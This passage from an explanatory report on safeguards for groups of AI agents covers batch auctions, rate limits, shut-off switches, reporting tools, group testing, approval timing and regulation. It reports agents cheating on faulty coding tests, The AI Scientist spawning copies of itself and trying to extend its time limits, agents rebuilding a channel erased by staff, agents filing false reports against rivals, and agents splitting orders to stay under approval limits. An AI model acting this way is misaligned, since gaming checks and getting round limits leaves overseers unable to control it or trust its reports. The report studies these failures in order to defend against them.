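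In a batch auction, the exchange collects all the orders that arrive during the interval and treats them as simultaneous. The dealer usually has time to cancel the offer. If it is still there, the ten traders have to compete on price, and they bid the price up towards $100.10 until almost no profit remains. A trader who is a millionth of a second faster than the dealer gains an advantage only if the news arrives in the last millionth of a second of the interval, which happens one time in 100,000.

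Budish and colleagues support their case with trading records from 2005 to 2011. Over that period, faster trading cut the typical duration of price gaps between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. The records are good evidence that the race exists, but they are not a trial of the auctions.

Batch auctions held every tenth of a second would not give people time to intervene. A disturbance that doubled at every auction would grow a thousandfold in ten auctions, or one second. Longer intervals would help, but everyone would wait longer to trade, and impatient traders might move to an exchange without auctions.

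The idea may suit markets for AI agents better, because customers can usually wait. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and show them together, which would remove the advantage of replying first.

### Rate limits and shut-off switches

A rate limit restricts how often an agent can act, which lengthens the cycle time. If the limit applies to each agent, it may do little to slow a group. At one message a minute each, 1,200 agents could still send 72,000 messages an hour, about as many as the agents in the July attack exchanged in five days. The operator also needs to limit the group's total activity and how many new agents it can start.

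Agents may try to get around limits they can change. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent called The AI Scientist, which could edit the code that ran its experiments. In one run it kept launching new copies of itself until a person stepped in. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of speeding them up. These are individual cases from one system, but they are a strong reason to enforce limits from outside the agents' environment.

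A shut-off switch stops agents even when nobody yet understands the fault. At Knight Capital, staff tried to diagnose and repair the software while it was still trading, and their mistaken repair increased the losses. It would have been safer to cut off all the firm's orders, even though that is a cruder measure.

Stopping agents suddenly can leave a payment half made or a database half changed, and it also removes any agents that were correcting the disturbance. Operators therefore need to practise using the shutdown switch, and agents that make changes in several steps need a way to undo them.

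### Giving agents a way to report broken tasks

The safeguards tested so far limit what agents can do without changing their goals. Agents given an impossible task have less reason to cheat if they can report the problem. In the trial with faulty coding tests, Gomez gave agents a reporting tool, a written policy against cheating, both, or neither, and ran each condition 360 times.

| Share of runs with cheating | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
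|---|---|---|
| No written policy | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The tool alone reduced cheating, though less than the policy did, and the combination worked best. With both, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and all 19 remaining cases came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more with only the tool or only the policy than with neither, although each rate is based on only 45 runs.

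Agents with both safeguards solved about as many tasks as those with neither (52.5% and 50.6%), and their runs cost about the same, so the agents were not just reporting problems to avoid work.

Across both conditions with the tool, 153 of 154 reports identified the real fault. Monitoring the agents' visible reasoning and code comments revealed the fault in 38.2% of runs, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3%. Agents often noticed a fault without mentioning it in their final answer, so many seem to need an explicit invitation to report.

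The instructions told agents that the tool existed and that reporting was always better than gaming the tests. Gomez acknowledges that this advice may account for part of the effect. Repeating the test with a neutral description of the tool would separate the effect of the advice from that of the tool itself.

Gomez's agents worked alone, but a rough calculation suggests that in a group the tool would be better at raising an alarm than at preventing cheating. With both safeguards, agents filed a report in 26.4% of runs. If ten agents faced the same faulty task and acted independently, there would be a 95% chance of at least one report, but also a 42% chance that at least one agent would cheat.

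Competition among agents could make the reports less reliable. Gomez cites work by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate their competitors. Agents might also forge reports in one another's names. An operator would need to verify who sent a report and independently check the reported fault, which takes time.

OpenAI says difficult tasks without a "safe exit" were one of the patterns behind the July attack. It proposes rewarding agents during training for identifying a broken task and stopping. This could work better than adding a tool later, which Gomez warns may not overcome a strong habit from training.

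### Changing the connections

Removing a shared channel can stop a shortcut from spreading only if agents can't build another channel. After staff erased their message board, the agents at OpenAI had a new one within about 19 hours of starting work. A written ban is even weaker. In one ROGUE-AI test, most of the stuck agents posted messages despite a rule against it. Warnings about a known hazard and its consequence worked better.

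Fewer connections also mean fewer chances for agents to correct one another. An operator could instead keep one human-readable channel and route messages through a checker. The checker would also need testing, because an error there could reach every agent.

Using several different models reduces the chance that all agents fail together. Reid and colleagues warn that managers may instead choose a single model out of caution. A government that standardises on one well-tested model has less to test and maintain, but any flaw in that model affects every department. However, a mix of models also finds more loopholes than a single model, and in Lee's simulated markets mixing models didn't reliably lower prices.

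### Testing agents together before release

The guide by Reid and colleagues comes from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The guide sets out a procedure for an organisation that controls all the agents in its system. That organisation first maps what each agent does, which agents depend on it and where there is no backup, then looks for six kinds of failure.

| Possible failure | Example of a test |
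|---|---|
| One agent's error spreads | Plant an error in a sealed-off copy of the system and measure the total cost |
| Agents misunderstand one another | Search their messages for ambiguous terms, then vary the wording |
| Agents share a blind spot | Give each agent the same unfamiliar case and compare the answers |
| Agents conform to a wrong view | Show an agent invented answers from its peers and see if it abandons a correct one |
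| Agents fail to anticipate others | Ask each agent to predict what the others will do, then check |
| Agents' goals conflict | Simulate months of work and compare each agent's score with the organisation's results |

For example, one agent in a factory's supply chain might misread a sales chart and forecast demand for 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A second agent then orders the materials, a third rearranges production and a fourth books the lorries. The testers plant this error and add up what it would cost. They also time how long a manager takes to find its source. This directly measures part of the response time, which tests of individual agents don't do.

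Testing proceeds in four stages: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated copy, a small pilot with extra supervision, and full use with monitoring. At each stage, the testers compare the results with a baseline, such as a single agent or a human team. If the results contradict those of an earlier stage, the testers investigate before going further. They also try to break the system, for instance by adding a malfunctioning agent or cutting off a tool.

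Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, because real conditions are harder to predict. This doesn't work if the simulation had no failures, because the result is zero whatever the factor. It would be better to multiply the highest failure rate that is plausible given the results. After 300 independent runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, so a factor of five would mean planning for 5%.

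The procedure is a reasonable way to find problems, but Reid and colleagues don't report a trial showing that it reduces them. They describe it as a starting point for a field without mature standards. It focuses more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones. It also doesn't cover agents that belong to other organisations, so a company could pass every test and still have problems when its agents interact with those agents.

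### When human approval can work

Whether people can stop a growing disturbance follows from the formula for T, the time they have to intervene. If the disturbance grows by half in each cycle and causes harm once it is 1,000 times its original size, T is about 17 cycles. A team that needs 20 minutes to respond would face these situations:

| Time per cycle | Time before harm | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
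| 1 second | 17 seconds | Only an automatic stop |
| 1 minute | 17 minutes | People, if an automatic pause gives them more time |
| 10 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes | People, if they are watching |

In the middle case, a 15-minute pause would give the team 32 minutes, provided the disturbance didn't keep building during the pause. An automatic stop can therefore give people time to decide whether to restart.

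Requiring approval before an action can stop even a fast loop, because the agents have to wait, but it takes a lot of work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. A person approving them as they came would have had about 12 seconds for each. At one minute each, the approvals would have taken about 12 days without a break.

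Approval is therefore practical only for a small number of important actions, such as large payments or irreversible changes. Agents may also find ways around approval thresholds. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, one agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so another splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. A limit on total daily spending would catch this.

Frequent approvals can also make people careless. Reid and colleagues warn that supervisors who rarely see a mistake may come to trust the system too much and lose the skills they need to correct it. An organisation can check for this by occasionally planting a known error in the requests and counting how many reviewers catch it.

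### What authorities require and advise

#### Trading rules

The most detailed requirements apply to financial trading, and they cover simple programs as well as AI agents. EU rules from 2017 require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Firms must also limit the size and number of orders, and stop an algorithm after a set number of repeated trades until a member of staff restarts it. Their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

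In the US, the SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to have risk controls. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists these controls alongside circuit breakers as protections against extreme price moves. The controls apply to each firm separately, so they complement the breakers, which respond to the combined effect of everyone's trading.

EU firms must also test that their algorithms will not contribute to disorderly trading. This requirement addresses interaction directly, but a firm can't test how its algorithms would behave alongside its rivals' algorithms because it has no access to them. Trading rules are designed for sudden failures, so they would miss a slow rise in margins like the one at German petrol stations.

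#### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Assessment under the EU AI Act mostly covers one model at a time. If a model poses a systemic risk as the Act defines it, its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from attack and report serious incidents. A company that connects a thousand agents running on that model doesn't take on these duties just by connecting them, even though it may be the only party able to test the agents together.

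The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing the problem. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. It lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that may create risk. It also treats harm that is fast, cascading or hard to reverse as more serious. But developers still assess their own models, and the code doesn't require them to test with other companies' agents.

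The Act also has rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring or credit decisions. Once these rules take effect, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, but the provision doesn't ensure that they will have enough time to do so.

#### Central banks and international bodies

Financial authorities have paid more attention to the combined effect of many AI systems. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in its 2024 report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading and lending more alike. The concern is mainly about correlated failure. The Board asks authorities to collect better information and check whether their existing rules are adequate, but the report is not binding.

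The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* report of April 2025 considers trading models that exploit one another's weaknesses in ways that amplify price moves. It also raises the possibility that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely, which would combine a shortcut with a feedback loop. The Bank presents this as a risk, not as something that has happened.

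The International Monetary Fund's October 2024 report on financial stability advised authorities and exchanges to consider whether AI trading calls for new or revised circuit breakers. China's experience suggests that they should test how traders would behave both just before a trading halt and after it. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to build their own AI systems. They point out that the usual penalties and rewards work poorly on a program that optimizes only for its objective, so a supervisor has to monitor both the people at a firm and the AI they use.

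The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio, came out in February, before the attack on Hugging Face. It warns that AI agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. It also recognises that agents can fail in new ways when they interact, but most of the evidence it reviews comes from tests of individual models. The report assesses evidence for governments but doesn't set rules or recommend specific policies.

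#### A proposal after the July attack

In response to the attack, METR called on AI companies to log serious incidents and let independent researchers lead or review the investigations. According to The Decoder, METR's May 2026 report on risks at leading AI companies had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

The investigators could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes, which would provide a matched control. An investigation could take weeks or months, so it would help prevent future incidents but not stop one in progress.

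METR, a non-profit, can't compel companies to take part in the investigations it proposes. The proposal does cover interaction between agents, because investigators would examine whether copies of a model had colluded. They would also check whether a company's planned fixes dealt with the cause of the problem, which OpenAI's repair of its package service in early July failed to do.
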